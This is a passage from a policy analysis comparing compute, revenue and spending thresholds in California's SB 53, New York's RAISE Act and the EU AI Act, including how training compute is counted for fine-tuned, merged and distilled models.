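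The cost reason also gets weaker over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed compute threshold gradually takes in developers with less money. SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by covering a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. But if a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $139 million at first, it would cost less than $100 million after about a year. Developers could then use somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP without being covered, and that limit would rise every year.

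### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds want compute to determine only which models someone must examine. The results of the examination would then determine which safeguards the developer must apply. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the same case for decisions about release. Some very large models may be harmless, and only an evaluation can show which.

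Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level and proceed to a more thorough assessment only if it is. They think cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties. Compute can reasonably trigger a notification, a round of tests and some precautions, such as better security during training. If the tests show little danger, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.

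Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone to sort developers. They conclude that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter. They find thresholds based on tested risks and actual impact more promising, but see practical problems with these too, because researchers still disagree about which tests to trust and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

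If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for tests it didn't need. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then has to run the tests that would reveal the danger. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low, even though it will catch some harmless models.

A low threshold also has drawbacks. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought including models from 10^24 FLOP upwards would give a large margin of safety but burden many developers whose models would later prove harmless. Regulators would have more work too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, over 200 models exceed 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

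### The state laws have only part of the filter

EU law is close to the two-stage design because a provider can contest its model's tier and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

Under the state laws, training compute alone decides whether a model can be examined. A frontier developer cannot leave its tier by proving that its model is harmless, and officials cannot bring in a dangerous model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A model below the threshold is not covered even if the developer's own tests show that it could help someone build a weapon.

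Above the compute threshold, a developer's revenue determines whether it faces the second stage. For large frontier developers, the framework and risk assessments amount to an evaluation after the compute filter, although each company writes its own rules. Smaller frontier developers have exceeded the same compute threshold but don't have to evaluate anything.

The lower tier's light duties fit Heim and Koessler's advice about crude measures, since little is lost if a model turns out to be harmless. Models below 10^26 operations are a harder problem, because the state laws have nothing there to compensate for the measure's crudeness.

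In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo recommended using compute as the initial filter and adding capability thresholds to make up for its limits. California combined compute with revenue instead. Arnold and Bernardo also warned that legislators would probably leave out a way to update the thresholds unless someone championed it, and that the law might then soon stop covering the systems it was written for.

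### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, has argued against both steps in the reasoning from compute to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws heavily on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab, so the two works are not independent. Cohere also has a commercial interest in which models regulators examine.

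On the first step, Cohere argues that developers can improve a model with little or no extra training compute by removing duplicates from its data, fine-tuning it, giving it tools or distilling a stronger model into it. In one of Cohere's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

This example is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, while the laws measure training compute in operations. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens. Small models often train on far more text per parameter, so the difference in compute may be much smaller than the difference in size.

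The second step is from capability to risk. Cohere points out that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. The Institute for Law & AI's article describes a case from drug discovery in which researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a tool for designing molecules, so that it looked for toxic ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialized models like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

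Hooker's main concern in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and she expects hard-coded thresholds to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the passages where she says this.

This concern has become more serious because developers can give a finished model more inference compute, the computation it uses for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But the gains can level off, so a model as capable as GPT-4 may not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. A threshold that included inference compute would be awkward to apply, since a model's tier would depend on how people used it.

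### How the defenders reply

Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker gives too little attention to the purpose of compute thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, so they would use it only as a filter. They would apply most AI rules regardless of compute, including those on copyright, discrimination and liability for harm. A specialized tool like MegaSyn would also need its own rules, because a threshold for general-purpose models is unlikely to cover it.

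They also argue that with the methods available at a given time, a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, but as methods improve over the years, the same capability takes less compute. Llama 3 8B came out after Falcon 180B, so Cohere's example is partly evidence of this improvement. Arnold and Bernardo similarly argue that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to do better.

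This is a good defence of using compute to rank models from the same year, but a weaker defence of a fixed threshold. If 10^26 FLOP was a sensible initial filter in 2023, it now misses models with the same abilities, because improved methods let developers train them with less compute. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators will have to update the threshold, but point out that the right direction is not obvious, because a lower threshold would still cover these models but would also cover more developers with little money.

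Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually. They also thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model catch up with models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues listed distillation, synthetic data and the shift towards inference among the developments that had made compute a less reliable measure.

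The defence is therefore stronger for the EU's threshold, which the Commission can amend, than for California's, which only the legislature can change.

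## What does company size add, and what does it get wrong?

The state laws use both a model's training compute and the revenue of the company that built it. Above the compute threshold, revenue determines how heavy a developer's duties are.

Supporters of revenue thresholds argue that larger companies can better afford the heavier duties, and that revenue shows how widely people use a company's products. These two reasons don't always apply to the same companies, and higher sales don't make a developer's model more dangerous.

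### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants lawmakers to base thresholds for AI developers on revenue instead of compute or training cost. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the firm's case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in rules that spare them.

They start with training cost. Unlike the cost of a building, it can be a poor guide to the developer's size and hard to attribute, because AI developers often build on each other's models. In one of their examples, a company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another company spent $40 million to pretrain. A $30 million threshold would cover the fine-tuning company only if the $40 million counted, and that company may have no way to find out how much the other spent.

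Appenzeller and Perault's most extreme case is a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on about a million worked answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, and the cost of all the two companies' research behind the model at close to $1 billion. Their estimate for the training run may be a little low. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the 6PD formula gives 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $2,300 at $2 per chip-hour. The research would still have cost more than 400,000 times as much.

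This shows that "training cost" needs a definition, but a law can supply one. A law that counted only training compute would not require anyone to add up Meta's research budget, though it would still have to specify who counts the compute used to train the original model.

They object that compute thresholds go out of date. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between the two, Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb" because AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years. Speed per chip exaggerates the problem, since newer chips also cost more. At the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, computation per dollar would rise about 27-fold in ten years, a much smaller increase that still supports his point.

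Revenue is a convenient measure because accountants already track it. A company with high revenue also has a product that customers buy, and can pay for lawyers and auditors. By contrast, Appenzeller describes seven-person start-ups, staffed mostly by computer science PhDs, where writing an impact report would be a major interruption.

Compliance work does not shrink in proportion to company size. If a risk framework and its supporting assessments cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, they would take 2.5 percent of revenue at a company with $80 million in sales, 0.4 percent at one with $500 million, and 0.0025 percent at one with $80 billion. Appenzeller and Perault give no measured compliance cost for a start-up or a mid-sized developer, so their case relies on this general reasoning and on what Appenzeller has seen in board meetings.

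Revenue is a weaker measure of reach. Millions of people may use an open-weight model without paying its developer, while another company might earn $600 million from a few large customers.

Appenzeller and Perault also warn that a low revenue threshold, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would catch start-ups. They prefer much higher figures, such as the $100 billion in a Texas proposal or the $550 billion in a federal competition bill. If applied to annual revenue, a $550 billion threshold would leave out most of the largest technology companies.

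a16z argues that even California's $500 million revenue threshold is too low for some start-ups. It cites a company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months, and says SB 53 would put this company in the same category as Google and Microsoft. That is not quite right, because SB 53 counts actual revenue in the preceding calendar year, while a run rate is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. If the company's monthly sales rose in a straight line from zero, it would have earned only about $300 million in its latest 12 months. To fall into that category, it would also need to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

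### From a cost test to a revenue test

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, measured size by a $100 million cost test for a single model and had no revenue test. Legislators added the cost test by amendment after critics warned about the falling price of compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

The bill also used training cost to set fines. If a model caused deaths or certain other harms, its developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a training run that cost $139 million, the maximum fines would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

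In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Adding a revenue test to a compute test doesn't address this objection, because it can only reduce the number of developers with heavy duties.

Other proposals added up everything a company had spent on training. Perault points out that some set no time limit. Under those proposals, a developer that spent $10 million a year would reach a $100 million threshold after ten years, even if it had never trained a large model.

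SB 53 took on its current purpose in July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced new duties for the largest AI companies. Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 changes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

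Because the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, a developer with $300 million in revenue doesn't need a risk framework, however large its model is.

The bill probably didn't cover small developers even before the removal of foundation models below the compute threshold. In an earlier California Legislature analysis, the bill's author said that it applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations. The change therefore mainly benefited large developers, by taking their smaller models out of the bill.

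Legislators also took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. An earlier California State Assembly analysis described that power as a way to keep up with the technology. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only advises the legislature each year, starting in 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

### Who wanted a size test, and who didn't

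The changes did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In a joint letter to legislators, they argued that the bill should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. Their members include large technology companies, whose smaller competitors get lighter rules under a size test, so the groups' commercial interest is roughly the opposite of a16z's.

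The letter quoted a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on general facts about a developer "seem to be generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and such a threshold could also catch large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

DeepSeek is a poor example for the letter's purpose, though. Its latest models at the time fell below SB 53's compute threshold, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under the law.

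Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53 and its lighter treatment of small companies. It wrote to legislators that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That supports a compute threshold but not an additional revenue test, because every company that the revenue test moves to the lower tier has already started or finished a training run above 10^26 operations. The better argument for the revenue test is that such a company may not be able to afford the heavier duties.

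### Revenue can come late or not at all

An AI laboratory can spend large sums before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without releasing a product. Appenzeller says a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. If a laboratory with billions in investment and no sales trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be in the lower tier in all three states. It could easily afford a risk framework, so revenue would be a poor measure of its ability to pay.

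The laws also lag behind a company's growth because they use revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a frontier developer earns $100 million in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028, with sales growing at a constant percentage rate. By mid-April 2028 it is selling at a rate of $500 million a year, and by the end of December at about $2.6 billion a year. But its tier throughout 2028 depends on its 2027 revenue, so it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2029. It could release several models in that time without publishing a risk assessment for any of them.

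The delay also means that a company whose revenue falls from $600 million to $200 million keeps the heavier duties for another year, when it may be least able to pay for them.

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from outside AI. A retailer with $50 billion in sales and a small AI team has a hundred times the revenue needed for the upper tier.

The compute threshold prevents most of the trouble that Bommasani and colleagues expected here. The retailer has no duties under the state laws until it starts a training run above 10^26 operations, and a company training at that scale is doing more than trying out AI. If the retailer did train such a model, its revenue would be a good guide to whether it could afford an audit, though a poor guide to how many people used the model.

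### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose a different measure of company size. In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, they argue for entity-based regulation, in which facts about the developer as a whole trigger the rules. Ball later worked in the White House's science and technology office, and Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists him at OpenAI, which such rules would probably cover.

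Their sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research has to aim at general models with abilities comparable to typical human cognition. They present the dollar figure as an illustration, and say lawmakers could count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

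A spending test avoids some of the problems with revenue. It would cover a laboratory with a large budget but no sales. Because it includes planned spending, it can apply in the year a company expands. It would count a conglomerate's spending on AI but not its sales of cars or groceries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would need to update a company-size threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI was plainly a frontier company.

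The duties would cover the developer's conduct, including activities that have little to do with any one model:

- **Secrets.** A foreign government could steal a powerful training method and use it to build its own models. Rules about the handling of finished models would not prevent this.
- **Staff.** An employee could sabotage the systems that a company relies on for safety.
- **Internal use.** A company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on its other software and its trading strategy.
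- **Combinations of models.** A capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology could work with a weaker model that has such knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on continuing work by the company that runs it. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

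Entity-based rules could also avoid disputes about when a changed model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and what counts as substantial can be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report regularly on any major new abilities they have found, and disclose risky decisions between reports.

They accept that, as a step towards their proposal, a law could combine a compute trigger with duties on the whole company. The upper tier of SB 53 already does this in part. A large frontier developer's framework must cover internal governance, internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework applies only to frontier models and does not have to cover the security of training methods.

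A spending trigger also has to define which spending it measures. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so it would have to decide how much of their price to count as research, and in which year. These are familiar accounting problems, but companies and regulators can still dispute the answers, just as they can dispute how to count training operations.

The $1 billion figure is high compared with the cost of a training run. At the middle rate used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's total cost comes before the final run, which would bring the project to up to $1.4 billion. A developer that spread that spending over two years, or did its research more cheaply, could pass 10^26 FLOP without spending $1 billion in any one year.

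The table compares the trigger with the state laws from 2027. Developers B and C come from the earlier examples, and the AI spending figures are invented.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | AI spending | Tier under the state laws | Above $1 billion in AI spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Yes |
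| Developer B | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | $400 million | Frontier developer | No |
| Developer C | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | No tier | Yes |
| Retail conglomerate | 10^24 | $50 billion | $30 million | No tier | No |

The spending trigger would cover the laboratory and Developer C, which can both afford heavy duties but don't have them under the state laws. It would miss Developer B, which has trained one of the two largest models in the table. If lawmakers replaced the compute threshold with the spending trigger, B would lose even its present duty to report a serious incident.

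Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based rules for the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for those companies. They suggest that another set of entity-based rules might work if only a few such companies had dangerous models. If many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure against attacks.

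Their proposal is therefore better suited to supervising the largest developers than to finding medium-compute developers with dangerous models. Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold but also put developers in the upper tier if their spending is high enough. Anthropic has proposed a similar test that counts either revenue or spending. This change would give the well-funded laboratory heavier duties, but Developer B would keep its lighter ones.

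In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed California ballot measure that would also set entity-based rules. It would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by whether they do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale.

### How size matters in EU law

In the EU, company size mainly affects how a provider complies. Recital 109, part of the AI Act's non-binding introduction, calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to meet their duties without excessive cost.

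The EU usually defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Developer D, which has revenue of $80 million and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would probably exceed the turnover limit. It might still qualify with a small enough balance sheet, but its model would remain in the systemic-risk tier.

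The European Commission can also consider how widely people use a model when deciding whether to designate it. For business use, the figure is at least 10,000 registered business users, according to Bommasani and colleagues, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The number of users measures reach more directly than revenue does, and it also works for free models. The EU uses reach to add models to its upper tier, while the state laws use revenue to exempt companies from their upper tiers.

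### Staying just below a threshold

Companies near any threshold have a reason to stay below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that observers worry developers will keep their training runs just under 10^26 operations or organize their businesses to avoid passing $500 million in revenue. It gives no example of a company doing either.

Developers are probably more tempted to stay under the compute threshold than the company-size threshold. A developer that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, about 6 percent less, and lose little capability. If it had never started a larger run, it would have no duties as a frontier developer in any of the three states.

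Staying below $500 million in revenue would usually cost more. A growing company would have to turn away customers year after year, and it would still have the lower tier's duties. A company near the threshold might delay a few contracts from December to January, but that would normally keep it below the threshold for only one more year.

A developer could also try to lower its reported training compute without changing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions about training compute, including whether to count failed runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the answers that give the lowest total, and regulators might then have to audit its training records.

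A company could also split in two, with one firm training the model and the other selling access to it, so that neither had both the compute and the revenue. SB 53 blocks the simplest version of this by combining the revenue of companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to similar rules in banking and labour law, and expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. Arrangements between separately owned companies would be harder to deal with. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that companies might outsource their training to reduce what counts against them. It is unclear whether a court would then treat the customer as the one that "has trained" the model.

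Researchers could test whether developers are avoiding the compute threshold by looking for an unusual number of models just below 10^26 operations. They would need reliable compute figures, but sources disagree even on whether any model has reached the threshold. Brookings says that none has and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Even a cluster below the threshold would not prove avoidance, since developers might have stopped there because they ran out of money or chips. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, but the state laws do not require developers to disclose why they chose the size of a training run.

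## Whose compute counts when one model is built from another?

A developer can cross a compute threshold after its main training run has ended. The company in the earlier example trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens, using 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it uses another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the model's total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and the company becomes a frontier developer under California law.

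*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law firm Orrick reads the definition the same way in its summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In this example, reinforcement learning that uses about 4 percent of the pretraining compute is enough to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning that used 1 percent, which Heim and Koessler considered usual in 2024, would have left the total at 9.7 × 10^25.

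When the company enters the tier depends on its plans. SB 53 covers anyone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so a company that planned the reinforcement learning from the start was a frontier developer when pretraining began. A company that decided on it later, perhaps after poor test results, became one only then. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart without internal planning documents.

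In the EU the same thing can happen at a tenth of the scale. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining needs just over 10^24 FLOP of further training to pass 10^25. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before pretraining starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, including after release. An update a year after launch could therefore put a model in the systemic-risk tier.

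### What belongs in the total

SB 53 gives little detail beyond that one sentence. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting more broadly, to include nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project.

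| Use of compute | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning only to make a model refuse criminal requests | Counts | Counts | Exempt if it adds no capability |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Exempt | Counts |
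| Training the models that go into a merged model | Unclear | Counts | Counts, except free open models from others |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | Exempt | Counts if the developer trained it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not mentioned | Exempt | Exempt if it only reduces risk |

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, all of this compute counts, including the compute used to generate the discarded text, because the developer needed the full set to select from.

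The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This makes sense for a company that finds the data online, but much less for the company that generated it. On a literal reading, a developer could publish its synthetic data and subtract 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its total.

Compute from an abandoned training run probably doesn't count under SB 53, which refers to "the original training run". The EU guidelines also exempt that compute if it helped only by teaching the staff something, but they count it if the developer starts the next run from the abandoned model's weights.

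Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. This takes little compute, but the guidelines add up the compute used to train all the original models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. In California, a merged model might be a "material modification" of an earlier model, but SB 53 does not specify whether the compute from both original training runs would count.

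Developers can also combine models without changing their weights. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, describes a system in which six openly available models build on each other's answers. The system beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chatbot answers. Neither SB 53 nor the guidelines clearly require adding up the compute of models that stay separate in this way.

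### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues want rules that developers can follow but can't easily game. They propose that regulators:

1. count all the compute and money a developer spends on developing a model, including on failed versions and teacher models;
2. exclude resources that others have made openly available for free;
3. exclude work that only reduces risks to society;
4. accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available;
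5. require an itemized report that an auditor can check;
6. set separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that either can trigger duties;
7. update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The first principle is meant to counter an incentive created by narrow counts. If teacher models or discarded versions are exempt, developers have a reason to shift more of the work to them. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

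They exempt open resources partly because a developer who downloads a model may have no way to know how much compute went into it. They also argue that anyone can already get the abilities of a free model. But a developer could abuse the exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it as an "open resource". To prevent this, they suggest still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

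The sixth principle differs from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. A developer can often lower one by raising the other, since paying people to write training data is expensive but takes no compute, while generating the data with a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Making the two thresholds independent makes this trade less useful for avoiding the rules.

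A broad count can also cover too many models. If a developer trains one large teacher and ten small students, the teacher's compute counts towards every student, however weak some of them are. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that later helps with several models. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidelines that leave out discarded versions. They have links to one side of the debate, since all three work for or receive funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

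### Distillation within one company

The counting rules differ most for distilled models. Suppose the company with the 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP model uses it as a teacher to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on this text, which takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Compute included | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
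| SB 53, on the likeliest reading | Training the student | 9 × 10^23 |
| Commission's guidelines | Training the student and generating the text | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | Training the student, generating the text and training the teacher | 1.11 × 10^26 |

The student may have inherited much of the teacher's ability, but its total is under 1 percent of California's threshold and about half of the EU's. Only the broad count puts it above 10^26.

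The law is less certain than the table suggests. A company can also make a small model by cutting parameters out of a large one and retraining what is left. That looks more like a modification of the earlier model, so the compute from the original training run would probably count under SB 53.

The Commission's guidelines are also ambiguous about whether a distilled student counts as the same model as its teacher. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its pretraining run as further development of the same model, but they mention that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends. If the student is the same model as its teacher, it stays in the systemic-risk tier regardless of its own compute total. But then the exemption for the teacher's training compute would make little difference when one company trains both.

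Harned describes how a company might exploit distillation by training a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, keeping it off the European market and selling only a student below the threshold. He doubts this would always work, because the EU can also classify models by their capabilities. The strategy might also fail because, under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally in a process essential to a product it supplies to others. A teacher that generated a product's training data might count as on the market for this reason, although the guidelines don't address that case.

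When the teacher model belongs to another company, the student model's developer may not know how much compute its queries to the teacher used. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate that amount from the price it paid for the queries and the market price of compute.

### The EU's one-third rule

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission makes such a company the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use compute as an indication of this, and count the company as a provider if its modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute.

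Suppose a company modifies a model that has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using one third of that compute would mean spending 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $4 million at the middle rate used earlier. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute would use 9 × 10^22 FLOP and would not make the company a provider.

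The Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama used about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. If Meta trained that Llama on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, over 1,200 times what DeepSeek used.

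A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic-risk model | 1.06 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

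The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. A company that fine-tunes the first model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP uses far less than one third of that model's actual training compute, but nearly three times the fallback threshold. It would become a provider only because the original developer had kept its compute secret. If the developer has published the model's parameter and token counts, the company can avoid this by estimating the training compute from them.

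A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule can leave a large model without a provider in the upper tier. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company added less than one third of the original compute, so by that measure it isn't a provider, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. If three companies in turn each added 30 percent of the original compute, the total would nearly double, and each company would still be below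 one third. The Commission could still intervene if the model's capabilities had changed significantly, since the compute figure is only indicative.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. Some developers keep the model's weights but let customers fine-tune it through an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's software to the model. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor, so the original developer might count as the modifier even though the customer supplied the data.

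### California and New York dropped their rules on derived models

The California Legislature's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a similar rule with a fixed figure. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. At the middle rate, that many operations would cost about $42 million, so the compute test would have been harder to meet than the cost test.

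For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fixed threshold is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the fixed threshold would be only 3 percent of the original compute, so SB 1047 would have covered many more modifications of very large models than the EU rule does.

Below that figure, the original developer kept some responsibility for what others did with its model. The bill called certain copies and modified versions "covered model derivatives". It required the developer to test whether these posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and barred the developer from releasing the model if they did. This would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models, who can't control later fine-tuning. But the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning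 cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the cheap fine-tuning most people do, which the drafters may not have intended.

SB 53 has no category for models built from other models. A fine-tuned version of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may still be a frontier model, because the compute from the original training run counts. But the act defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", so a company that downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations is probably not a frontier developer. In that case, it would have no duties under SB 53, even if it removed the model's safeguards and released the result.

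SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. A large frontier developer that releases its model's weights may therefore have to consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses catastrophic risk, though the act doesn't say so explicitly.

New York's original RAISE Act had a clause on distilled models, but legislators removed it in March 2026. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment replaces the original article with one that uses California's definitions, so a distilled model now falls under the act only if it meets the 10^26 threshold itself.

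The clause may have disappeared simply because New York adopted California's wording. In her memorandum on the original act, Governor Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This general objection doesn't show that she opposed covering distilled models.

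### Should companies that modify models have their own duties?

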